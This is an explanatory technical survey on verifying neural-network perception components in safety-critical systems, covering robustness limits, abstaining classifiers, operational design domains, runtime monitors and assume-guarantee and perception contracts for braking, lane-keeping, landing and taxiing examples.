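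The tool was tested on 817 problems with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. An earlier tool that did not split problems solved 115, and the new tool solved another 204, leaving 61% unsolved. The image problems were stated as global guarantees but covered only pairs of images close to a given seed image. The aircraft collision-avoidance problems, whose networks have only a few inputs, used the operating ranges from the original benchmark.

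### Why a classifier cannot be robust everywhere

No useful classifier is globally robust, so even unlimited computing power would not let an engineer prove that one is. If a classifier labels one image "cat" and another "dog", an engineer can change the first image gradually into the second, in steps no longer than ε. Global robustness requires the label to stay the same at every step. But the label starts as "cat" and ends as "dog", so it must change at some step, and the two images on either side of that step violate global robustness.

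If ε allows each pixel value to change by 8/255, the walk from any image to any other takes at most 32 steps. So only a classifier that gives every image the same label can satisfy the requirement. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) also point this out in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*.

The argument works only if the contract covers every image along the way. An image halfway between a cat and a dog is not a natural photograph, so a contract that covers only natural photographs might avoid the problem, but its assumption would then have to include a definition of "natural photograph".

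A similar limit applies to a network that outputs a number, although its output can change gradually. Suppose the camera network outputs 5 m for one image and 80 m for another. If the first image is changed into the second in 32 steps of at most ε = 8/255, at least one step must change the estimate by 75/32 ≈ 2.3 m or more. No network with these two outputs can guarantee a δ below 2.3 m for all possible images at this ε, even though the contract allows an error of only 2 m. At ε = 1/255, the limit is about 0.3 m.

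Ordinary code has abrupt boundaries too. The brake controller brakes fully at an estimate of 29.9 m but not at 30.1 m. This is harmless because the engineer chose the threshold and knows that both actions are safe there. No one chose a neural network's boundaries or knows where most of them are.

### Letting the network abstain

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an output, ⊥, that means "no answer". Two inputs within ε of each other may then get different outputs only if one of the outputs is ⊥. Any path from an input classified as cat to one classified as dog therefore crosses a band of abstentions more than ε wide.

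The method decides when to abstain using an upper bound on how fast each class's score can change. Suppose "cat" scores 3, "dog" scores 1, and each score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. Within a distance of 0.2, the cat score can fall no lower than 2.2 and the dog score can rise no higher than 1.8, so "cat" still wins and the network can answer. Within a distance of 0.3, the cat score could fall to 1.8 and the dog score could rise to 2.2. The order might reverse, so the network abstains.

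To guarantee global robustness at ε, it is enough to check whether the label stays the same within a distance of ε/2 of each input. If two inputs within ε of each other passed this check with different labels, the input halfway between them would need both labels.

The method is useful only if the bounds are small. Leino and colleagues therefore count abstention as an error during training, which discourages large bounds. They calculate the network's bound by multiplying the bounds of its layers, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet, but the product for Leino and colleagues' much smaller CIFAR-10 network is only 15.8.

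The table shows the loss in accuracy for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 36/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The figures for AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025), two later networks with similar guarantees, come from *LipNeXt* (2026).

| Test images and network | Accuracy, no abstention | Correct and guaranteed robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 85.7% | 0.0% |
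| CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary training | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Leino and colleagues | 35.5% | 22.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the network of Leino and colleagues abstains on 18.6% of the test images even though it would have classified them correctly. The guarantee also covers only very small changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a change of length 36/255 can alter 1,296 of them by one step each. BRONet's guaranteed accuracy falls from 29.0% to 12.1% when the permitted length triples.

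*LipNeXt* reports better results than both later networks on nearly every measure. More training data also helps, but with diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, cites a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to guaranteed accuracy.

Athavale and colleagues propose a different exception for inputs near a boundary. They require two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label unless the network's confidence is at or below a threshold for both. They tested this requirement on networks with up to 50 neurons. For a network that rates credit risk, they found violations at thresholds below 0.7 and proved that the network met the requirement at thresholds above 0.75. Larger image classifiers may not meet it at any useful threshold, since the network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked was highly confident in its wrong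 answers.

A network that always abstains is perfectly robust, so the contract must limit when or how often the network may abstain. The brake controller also needs a rule for what to do when it receives no estimate.

### Choosing the distance

The meaning of ε depends on how the contract measures distance. Most verification methods measure it in pixel values, using either the largest change in any one value or the Euclidean length of the whole change. Both measures simplify calculation, but neither corresponds well to physical changes in the scene in front of a camera.

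A distant pedestrian might fill 5 by 10 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Erasing the pedestrian by changing each of the 150 colour values in those pixels by 0.3 is a change of Euclidean length 3.7. Faint noise that changes every value in the image by 8/255 has length 12.2. A Euclidean limit that allows the noise therefore also allows erasing the pedestrian, and a detector that is robust within that limit would have to give the same answer with and without the pedestrian.

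Limiting the largest change in any one value avoids this problem, because 0.3 is much larger than 8/255, but it handles camera movement badly. Even a sideways shift of two pixels can change some values by almost 1, and an ε large enough to allow that shift would allow nearly every possible image. Estornell, Jung and Everett make the same objection in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025). They argue that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel, so a pixel bound that covers it is too loose to be useful.

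They measure change by the movement of objects instead. Their method divides a scene into objects and describes how each one can rotate, shift or change size. In one example, a robot arm has two links, with one angle known only to lie between 45 and 50 degrees and the other between 10 and 13 degrees. The method uses these ranges to calculate bounds on every pixel in the image, then passes the bounds through the neural controller and the equations of motion to find where the arm could go next.

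This fits physical change much better than a pixel norm does, but it requires an accurate model of how objects appear in the image. Estornell and colleagues tested it on simple simulations of the two-link arm, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, where an engineer can mark exactly which pixels belong to which object and how they move. A road scene contains far more objects, along with shadows, reflections and things that nobody listed in advance.

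Seshia and colleagues describe a more general version, *semantic robustness*, which compares descriptions of scenes. A description might include the positions of cars and pedestrians and the shape of the road. A process called rendering turns each description into an image. If two descriptions are similar, the network's outputs for the two images must be similar too. The researchers say that much work remains on how to choose the descriptions and model the rendering.

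This would suit the camera network well. If ε allows the vehicle's distance to change by 0.1 m, the walk from 5 m to 80 m takes 750 steps, and the estimate needs to change by only 0.1 m at each step. The 2.3 m limit came from measuring the distance between images in pixels. However, an attacker who can alter individual pixels can produce an image that matches no realistic scene, so a contract meant to cover such attacks also needs a pixel bound.

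### Criteria in the ISO/IEC standard

ISO/IEC lists four criteria for assessing robustness with formal methods. Each applies over a stated *domain*, the set of inputs that the network may receive.

| Criterion | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when the input changes |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when the input changes |
| Relevance | How the inputs rank by their influence on the output |
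| Reachability | Whether the system can get into a given set of states |

Stability is the property closest to robustness as defined above. An engineer can check whether the output varies by less than a threshold, which corresponds to δ, or search for the largest domain on which the output is stable. The standard requires a stability property for any proof that a network still performs well on noisy inputs.

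Sensitivity matters because a network that outputs 40 m for every image is perfectly stable. The 2022 draft explains that a sensitive network responds to informative changes, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Apparently by mistake, the published edition's note says that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output in such cases.

Relevance could show whether the distance estimate depends more on the vehicle ahead than on a billboard beside the road. Reachability concerns the network together with its surroundings, for example whether the gap to the vehicle ahead can reach zero. An engineer can also start from the requirement that the gap never reaches zero and work backwards to the largest error the network may make.

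## Stating the assumption about which inputs are covered

The camera network's contract assumes daylight, a dry road and a vehicle 5 to 80 m ahead, which are all conditions in the world. An engineer could instead limit the network's input values, or require new images to come from the same source as the training images. These assumptions cover different sets of images, and each leaves something important that can't be determined from a single image.

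### Conditions in the world

An *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, where it covers the weather, places and times of day in which the whole vehicle is meant to operate. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, has adapted it to individual machine-learning components. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that limits written for the whole system do not always match limits in the network's data.

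The example is a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Its domain requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside an approach cone. The cone sets ranges for six quantities, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. Simple rules can check these ranges using data from position and motion sensors. The dataset doesn't record the weather, so the monitor in the experiment checked only the cone.

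Only 64% of the training images in this dataset lay inside the cone, so training data can differ substantially from a stated domain even when people prepare both for the same task.

The opposite mismatch, in which an input meets the contract's conditions but is unlike the training data, is more dangerous. Suppose all the training images came from clean lenses, and the car's camera photographs a van 40 m ahead, at noon on a dry road, through a lens smeared with grease. Every condition in the contract still holds. Dario and colleagues produced similar cases by adding blur, noise, fog and other corruptions to 2,212 test images without changing the recorded position of the aircraft. A monitor that checks only the position cannot tell the corrupted images from the originals.

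An engineer can add "clean lens" to the list, but there will always be conditions that nobody thought of. The image also isn't enough to confirm that the listed conditions hold. An underexposed photograph taken at noon can look like dusk, and a wet road can look dry. To check that the vehicle is 5 to 80 m away, the car would need the distance the network is supposed to estimate.

### Limits on the numbers in the image

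A program can check limits on the raw input exactly. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes monitors that observe the ranges and frequencies of a component's inputs. A range is informative for a speed or an altitude but much less so for an image, because even a completely black frame has all its values between 0 and 1.

A much stricter assumption is that the image lies within ε of a known image for which engineers have proved local robustness. Even a second photograph of the same scene can fail to meet it. Suppose sensor noise has a standard deviation of 2/255 in each value. Two photographs of the same motionless scene would then differ by more than 8/255 in hundreds of their 150,528 values, so a robustness proof for the first photograph with ε = 8/255 would not cover the second.

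The assumption could instead be that the image differs by at most ε from the one the camera would have recorded without disturbance. This applies to any scene and suits contracts about attackers. However, the car never has the undisturbed image, so it can't measure the difference.

### The training distribution

Developers often assume that the images a network receives in use come from the same distribution as its training images, meaning that the same process produces both, with the same proportion of each kind of image. If this holds, accuracy on a test set from that distribution predicts average accuracy on the road. The image taken through the greasy lens violates this assumption, because the process that produced the training images used only clean lenses.

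The assumption is about the process that produces the images, so one image can't confirm it. A strange image doesn't prove it false either, because rare images turn up in any large collection. Developers also have only a sample from the distribution. The white paper describes monitors that compare the distribution seen in operation with the one seen in training, but this takes many images, and the car has to decide whether to brake based on the latest one. Methods that judge single images compare each image's score with a threshold, which introduces other errors.

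Even a perfect check would not show whether the car's estimate is right, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a monitor should discard incorrect predictions, and that looking for unfamiliar inputs is a poor way to do it. Dario and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a network is correct its *model scope*. An engineer could write "the input is within the model scope" as the assumption, but the contract would then be true by definition, and checking the assumption would require knowing the right answer.

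### What published guarantees assume

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed the assumptions that researchers make about cyber-physical systems, such as cars and robots, in which software controls machinery. They treat an assumption as the bridge between a result about a model and a fact about the real system:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

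Here m is the model, x the data used in design, w the real system, e its surroundings, and u all four together. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model satisfies the guarantee Ĝ and the assumption A holds for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system satisfies the corresponding guarantee G.

The survey covers 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 are on verification, 36 on control and 25 on assurance during operation. Li and colleagues first marked each guarantee, the assumptions behind it, and anything the paper said about what happens if those assumptions fail. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" as well as the word "assume". They then compared and merged their notes to develop 14 labels for assumptions and 9 for guarantees, and grouped the assumption labels into four categories. They identified 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, many with more than one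 label. To check consistency, they coded a sample of 10–20% of the material twice.

More than half of the assumption labels (53.8%) concerned modelling, for example how a paper simplifies the system or how far its model is valid. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance or feasibility guarantees. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare for every kind of guarantee, and mostly concerned properties fixed in training, such as a bounded Lipschitz constant.

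These shares are rough. Li and colleagues say that their search probably favoured work on modelling and verification over work on perception, and that their broad label for abstractions may have included assumptions that belonged under other labels. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone who wants to rely on a published safety proof for a car with a camera.

A sensing assumption can be precise. For example, a 2021 paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay gives a safety guarantee that holds if at most k measurements go missing in any window of m. A program can check this assumption by counting missing measurements, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a network will recognise the next vehicle.

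### Learning the boundary from failures

If engineers can't list the conditions in which a network is reliable, a program might learn them from simulated failures. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) proposes a method for this. It defines the operational design domain as the conditions in which using the component does not endanger the system. A learned monitor predicts from a sequence of measurements whether the system is about to leave that domain. The method needs no access to the network's internals.

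Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, gives the definitions and tries a variant. The engineer chooses which measurements the monitor receives and how many time steps ahead, d, it must predict. A sequence of measurements belongs to the domain if every drive that could have produced it stays safe for the next d steps.

To train the monitor, the engineer simulates many drives, labels each sequence by whether a safety violation follows, and trains a classifier to predict the labels. The engineer then tests the classifier on new simulated drives, adds its mistakes to the training data, and retrains it. These mistakes, called counterexamples, include missed violations and false alarms.

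The definition is very strict if the measurements leave out something important. Suppose the car can measure light and rain but not fog, so the reading "bright and dry" fits both clear and foggy air. If some foggy drives with this reading end in a crash, the reading lies outside the domain even on a clear day, and the car might never be allowed to drive itself. A learned monitor can be more lenient, but it will then miss some dangerous drives.

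Cluitmans trained decision trees as monitors to stop a simulated car from hitting a parked one. In simple scenarios, this led to very few collisions and a stable alarm rate. In more complex ones, the monitors raised far too many alarms. The work is a bachelor's thesis that covers three scenarios and uses a basic type of classifier, so more advanced classifiers may do better. They would still learn only about failures that the simulator can produce.

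### Tuning contracts against simulation

A contract can be too strong for the component to meet, or too weak to make the system safe even if every component meets its contract. *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2024) describes a procedure that tests for both problems.

Engineers write contracts for a car's perception, its control and the surrounding traffic. They use a model checker, a program that searches an abstract model for any sequence of events that breaks a requirement, to test whether the contracts together rule out a crash. If they don't, at least one contract is too weak. Monitors then check the contracts on simulated drives, where the simulator supplies the true positions. If a component breaks its contract but the engineers consider its behavior acceptable, the contract is too strong and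 they loosen it. If the behavior is unacceptable, they have found a fault. They repeat both checks after each change.

Goyal and colleagues applied this to InterFuser, an existing AI driving system, on a simulated highway with two other cars. The perception contract allowed a position error of up to 2 m. InterFuser's perception broke the contract in 169 of 288 drives, and the car crashed in 62. At least 107 of those 169 drives therefore ended without a crash, so the contracts revealed many failures that counting crashes would have missed.

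The model checker also found a gap in the contracts. The car could be far enough away not to brake at one moment and too close to stop at the next. An extra contract closes this gap by requiring that the surrounding traffic never cause such a jump. In 146 of the 288 simulated drives, other cars cut in and broke this contract, so the proof that the car will not crash does not apply to those drives.

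Goyal and colleagues conclude that their assumptions about traffic were correct, because the traffic broke no contract during the dangerous stretch just before each crash. But the extra contract applies only while the car is not yet in danger, so the traffic could not have broken it during those stretches.

The monitored contracts also differ from the ones the model checker proved. The monitors count a vehicle as ahead only if it is within 20 m, the range of InterFuser's perception, while the proof has no such limit. At 15 m/s and the model's braking rate of 4.6 m/s², the car needs about 24 m to stop. If it fails to brake for a stationary vehicle 22 m ahead, the monitors record no violation, even though the car can no longer stop in time.

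### When the assumption fails

A classical contract guarantees nothing about a run that breaks its assumption, so one wet patch in the last kilometre can void the guarantee for the whole drive. The step-by-step requirement used earlier to break circular reasoning preserves the guarantee for the part of the drive before the wet patch, but not for the part after it.

A supplier can exploit this by writing a narrow assumption. Any network satisfies a contract whose assumption never holds. The assumption "Images follow exactly the training distribution" almost never holds, because no road reproduces the exact mix of scenes in a training set. After any accident, the supplier could argue that the image was out of distribution. Li and colleagues count a condition as an assumption only if it can both hold and fail, which at least excludes conditions that can never hold.

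Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a component report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail. This would stop the brake controller from using a bad estimate as if it were reliable. The approach works only if something detects the failure, and the controller still needs a rule for what to do next.

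### Guarantees that weaken gradually

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose contracts that tolerate small violations. A violation of the assumption up to some limit should weaken the guarantee at most in proportion. For the camera network, such a contract might read

error ≤ 2 m + K × s,

where s is the shortfall from the assumed conditions and K is a constant. Suppose the contract assumes visibility of at least 200 m and K is 0.05. At a visibility of 140 m, s is 60 and the error can be at most 5 m. The car in the braking example would still stop with about 6 m to spare, which the original contracts could not establish.

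This contract requires that the car can measure s and that engineers know K. Visibility has a natural scale, but it is hard to say how far a greasy lens is from a clean one. K is a bigger problem because it limits how strongly the network's error can respond to a change in conditions, and small changes can have disproportionate effects on neural networks. Tests in fog could suggest a value for K, but they could not prove that every foggy image stays within the bound.

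Bensalem and colleagues developed the idea for agents, systems that use a language model to plan actions and carry them out through software or a robot. In their example, a robot brings water to care home residents. A *user layer* checks the robot's plan against its instructions and rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. An *operational layer* checks from sensor readings whether the surroundings are within the operational design domain. A *functional layer* controls movement and force while the robot acts. Each layer's guarantee holds with a certain probability and serves as the next layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single layer cannot do all these checks because the necessary information becomes available at different times.

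The operational layer can vary how strictly it limits the robot. It lets the robot use a dim corridor at limited speed but keeps it out of a room where a clinical procedure is taking place. However, the layer relies on the robot's own estimate of its surroundings, so a perception error could also corrupt the check on whether conditions suit the robot.

Gradual guarantees are even harder to define for language. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a suitable measure of distance between meanings. Changing "Room 12" to "Room 15" in an instruction alters one character but could send the robot into the restricted room, while two instructions with almost no words in common can mean the same thing. Bensalem and colleagues also say that the robot would still need to detect when it has left its domain altogether.

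### A separate guarantee for each situation

*CUBICS* avoids the need for a distance by dividing the operational design domain into situations, such as "clear, daytime" or "foggy, dawn or dusk", and giving each its own guarantee. The contract therefore still applies in fog, though the guarantee there may be much weaker.

The paper tests this on a network that detects people in road images. The measure is recall, the share of people in the images whom the network finds.

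| Situation | People in the images | Found | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The pooled figure is almost the same as the one for clear days, so readers can't tell from it how badly the network does in fog. Each estimate includes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the last row is (5 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 25% rather than 5/22 ≈ 23%. With only 22 people, the true recall in fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, even if the detections are independent. Several of the 22 may appear in the same image, which would make the estimate even less certain.

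The method reports this uncertainty separately, and an engineer has to account for it. A situation with no data gets an estimate of 50%, twice the figure for fog at dawn or dusk, only because nobody has tested it.

To apply the right guarantee, the car must identify which situation it is in. If the situation is uncertain, the method divides each new piece of evidence among the possible situations. With an 80% chance of clear weather and a 20% chance of fog, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in clear weather and 0.2 in fog. Wrong labels distort estimates more where data are scarce. In one test, moving even a small share of results from clear days into the category for fog at dawn visibly raised the estimate for fog.

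The method also assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays constant, so that past results apply to future drives. Defining situations more narrowly makes this more plausible but leaves less data for each. Twenty yes-or-no conditions would create more than a million situations, while the test set has only 10,000 images.

Finally, the list of situations must be complete. Otherwise, a greasy lens at noon would count as "clear, daytime", and the car would rely on the 65% recall measured for that situation even if the network could barely detect anyone.

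## Contracts derived from the errors the rest of the system tolerates

The 2 m bound in the camera network's contract is convenient for a proof, but the brake controller can cope with much larger errors at most distances. An engineer can therefore work out which estimates would make the controller cause a crash and forbid only those, instead of specifying what the network should output for each image.

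### Working backwards from the brakes

Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and the car keeps a constant speed of v m/s until it brakes. It covers 0.1v metres between images and needs v²/12 metres to stop. As long as the gap to the vehicle ahead is at least v²/12 metres, the car can stop in time. This condition has to stay true at every step, so engineers call it an invariant of the system.

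Full braking preserves the invariant. If the controller doesn't brake, the gap shrinks by 0.1v before the next image, so holding off is safe only if the gap is at least v²/12 + 0.1v. The controller brakes whenever the estimate is 30 m or less. The network's contract is therefore:

if the true gap is below v²/12 + 0.1v, the estimate must be at most 30 m.

At 15 m/s, this limit is 20.25 m. If the vehicle ahead is 60 m away, two almost identical images can produce estimates of 35 m and 79 m without affecting the car. Just below the limit, the estimate can be 9.75 m too long. At 10 m/s, the limit falls to about 9.3 m, and the estimate there can be more than 20 m too long.

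A contract derived from the errors the rest of the system tolerates suits a network that is sensitive to small input changes, because a jump in the estimate matters only when it stops the controller from braking in time. However, the contract covers only safety. A network that outputs 20 m for every image satisfies it, but the car would never move. Developers need a separate requirement to make the network useful.

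The same reasoning has a general form. Suppose C₁ = (A₁, G₁) is the contract for a whole system and C₂ = (A₂, G₂) is the joint contract of the parts that already exist. The *contract quotient* is the most permissive contract for the missing part:

C₁/C₂ = (A₁ ∩ G₂, (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂)).

The missing part's contract, called the quotient, lets that part assume that the system's surroundings are as agreed and that the other parts keep their guarantees. The missing part must then ensure that the system meets its requirement and that the other parts' assumptions hold. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) applies this to a warehouse robot whose missing part is the steering controller. The robot's perception locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly, so the quotient limits how fast the controller may turn it. A requirement only to reach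 the dock and stay 0.40 m away from a worker would omit this limit.

The quotient is only as permissive as the contracts it is derived from. The brake controller's contract assumes an error of at most 2 m, so the quotient would require the same of the camera network. The looser rule above came from analysing how the controller uses an estimate.

### Learning a contract for a lane-keeping car

For the brake controller, a few lines of arithmetic are enough. Steering is harder, because the effect of an error depends on the car's position, heading and speed together. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, developed a way to learn the permitted errors automatically. A *perception contract* is a bound on how far a network's estimate may stray from the true state, chosen so that the whole system stays safe. It has to meet two conditions:

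- *Conformance*: the network's estimates stay within the contract.
- *Preservation*: if the invariant holds and the controller acts on any estimate that the contract permits, the invariant still holds afterwards.

If the system starts safely and both conditions hold at every step, it stays safe, provided the engineers' model of the vehicle covers everything the real vehicle can do.

The main test used a simulated electric vehicle in a lane 4 m wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and the software uses them to estimate the car's distance d from the centre line and its heading error ψ. The controller turns the wheels by ψ + arctan(0.45d / speed), up to about 35 degrees either way.

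Astorga and colleagues combine the two true values into one number, V = √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians. Their strict invariant is that V never increases, which rules out harmless behaviour near the centre line. For example, if the car is 1 cm to the right of the line and the network estimates that it is 1 cm to the left, the controller steers slightly further right and V increases. The relaxed invariant allows V to increase as long as it stays at or below 1, which keeps the car well inside a lane whose edges are 2 m from the centre.

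The learning procedure starts from images with known true states. Each image gives a pair, the true state and the network's estimate, and the pair is acceptable if acting on the estimate preserves the invariant. A decision-tree learner proposes a contract, a set of nested yes-or-no tests that accepts every acceptable pair in the data. A solver searches the whole range of possible states for a pair that the contract accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the procedure adds that pair to the data as one to reject, and the learner proposes a new contract. This repeats until the solver finds no more such pairs.

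The solver works with approximations and sometimes returns false counterexamples, so a second solver checks them. If the first solver can produce only false counterexamples, the tool accepts the contract. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof.

The training data consisted of 24,144 pairs from three types of road, by day and at dawn. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions and tried to learn a contract for each. They call a region safe if every training pair in it is acceptable, and unsafe otherwise. The contract for an unsafe region covers only the acceptable pairs, so the network is already known to break it.

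They then tested the contracts on 800 simulated 20-second drives, each with at least 400 pairs. The table gives the results at a constant speed for contracts that use only the differences between true and estimated values.

| Invariant | Regions | Contracts found | Test pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Safe | 18 of 22 | 90.4% |
| Strict | Unsafe | 13 of 18 | 90.7% |
| Relaxed | Safe | 30 of 30 | 99.9% |
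| Relaxed | Unsafe | 8 of 10 | 79.6% |

Relaxing the invariant moved eight regions from unsafe to safe without changing the network. Contracts that use the true and estimated values separately did worse at constant speed, covering 33 of the 40 regions under the relaxed invariant. When the speed could vary between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, these contracts covered all 40.

The solver has checked each contract, so the contracts should accept almost no dangerous estimates. Nearly all the errors in the last column should therefore be harmless estimates that the contracts reject. If so, about a fifth of the test pairs in the unsafe regions would cause false alarms under the relaxed invariant.

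One of the learned contracts shows how different these rules are from a uniform error bound. It applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre line and heading back towards it at 6 to 9 degrees. Count an error as positive if it would steer the car left, away from the line. If the two errors add up to less than 0.163 (metres plus radians), the contract requires only that the heading error be below 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees). It sets no limit on errors in the other direction, which make the car turn more sharply towards the line. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand.

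A contract can also reveal a bad estimate that happens to do no harm. In one image, the network mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane road, so its estimate placed the car in the left lane when it was in the rightmost. Acting on this estimate preserved the invariant at low speed but would have violated it at a higher speed. The contract rejects the estimate at any speed, while a check on the invariant alone would have missed the error at low speed.

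### Why engineers can only test conformance

The solver can check preservation because preservation depends only on the controller and the equations of motion. Conformance depends on images, and nobody has a complete description of which images the camera can record in each true state.

Testing can still give a statistical bound. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use Hoeffding's inequality. If a share p̂ of n independent samples conforms to the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

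p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Their main example is an aircraft that lands itself using a camera. The landing is safe if the aircraft stays inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. In 40,000 samples, 92.4% of the estimates conformed. With δ = 0.001, the inequality subtracts about 0.9 percentage points, so the true share should be at least 91.5%. (Strictly, the samples should be new ones, but the method fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure conformance.)

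This still falls far short of the conformance at every step that the safety proof requires. In 30 further simulated landings, about 400 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, or roughly 14 per landing. All 30 aircraft stayed inside the corridor, so isolated violations seem to do little harm here, but the proof doesn't show why.

The paper's main contribution is a way to find the conditions in which a contract works. The method first fits a contract to the network's errors across a wide range of conditions. If this contract is too loose to prove safety, the method removes conditions in which the estimates are poor and fits a new contract to the rest. For the landing system, it varied scene brightness and sun angle, and needed 12 rounds. Eight of ten landings simulated in the rejected conditions left the corridor.

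The accepted conditions form an irregular shape. The system failed in some scenes of normal brightness because glare from the sun washed out the runway. It worked in darker scenes with the sun at the same angle because the sun made up for the dim light. An engineer writing an operational design domain by hand could easily have missed both effects.

A different approach replaces the camera with a mathematical model so that a program can analyse the entire loop. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train a small network to generate the image that a camera would record in each state. The image also depends on a few physical quantities, such as lighting, that each vary within a stated range. A verifier then computes bounds on the possible images, the resulting control actions and the motion that follows. On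 an emergency-braking problem with colour images, the method either proved safety or found a failure for over 80% of the possible starting states.

The resulting guarantee applies to the real car only as far as the generated images match real ones. Engineers can check the match only by comparing samples, so they still depend on testing, but now they must test the image generator.

### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

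Astorga and colleagues learned their contracts from the network's recorded estimates, whereas Păsăreanu and colleagues derived the permitted estimates without using the network.

One example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

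The simplest version of the model divides position into left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 m either side of the line. It divides heading into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. At each step, the controller reads an estimate and chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right.

The analysis first checks that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct, which exposes any mistakes in the controller. It then allows any estimate, so the aircraft can leave the taxiway. A program finds every sequence of events that ends in a violation and traces each one back to the last point where a different estimate could have prevented it. Forbidding the estimates made at those points leaves the *weakest assumption*. The system is safe with a given perception component if and only if that component satisfies this assumption.

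Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand section and heading right. In the model, going straight takes it off the taxiway, and turning further right breaks the heading limit. It has to turn left. The controller turns left for exactly three of the nine possible estimates, which gives this rule:

| True state | Permitted estimates |
|---|---|
| Right of centre, heading right | Right of centre, heading right |
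| | Right of centre, heading straight |
| | Near the centre, heading right |

The size of the error matters much less than its effect on the controller. If the aircraft is 7 m to the right of the line and heading 20 degrees to the right, the network is allowed to place it 2 m to the left with the same heading. The estimate is off by 9 m, but the controller still turns left. If the aircraft is 3 m to the right at 12 degrees, an estimate of 2.5 m and 11.5 degrees is off by only 0.5 m and 0.5 degrees, but it breaks the rule because the controller would go straight. The rule is this strict partly because the coarse model treats an aircraft 3 m from the line like one almost 8 m away.

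Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images. If the position and heading errors are independent, as the researchers' model assumes, TaxiNet in this state puts both position and heading in the correct section about 31% of the time. It gives one of the three permitted estimates about 74% of the time. The rule therefore permits most of the network's mistakes, but the network is still far from good enough, since about one estimate in four would take the aircraft outside its limits.

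The derivation uses no information about the network, so developers can apply the same rules to every new version. They can also test single images against the rules. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest training networks to satisfy the rules instead of matching the true state exactly. A learned perception contract describes errors that one network is known to make, so developers may have to learn it again after retraining. However, a weakest assumption can require more accuracy than any available network can achieve.

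### Monitoring with estimates alone

The rule in the table refers to the aircraft's true state, which isn't known during taxiing. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derive a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of TaxiNet's estimates, so a monitor can check it during operation.

This assumption is small enough to run easily. With three position sections, the model of the controller and the aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 sections, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. Computing that larger assumption took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

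Without the true state, the monitor must reject a sequence of estimates if any true path that fits it could be unsafe, even if the aircraft is on a safe one. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that removing information in this way can make the assumption stricter but never more permissive. In some systems, no sequence of estimates would be acceptable.

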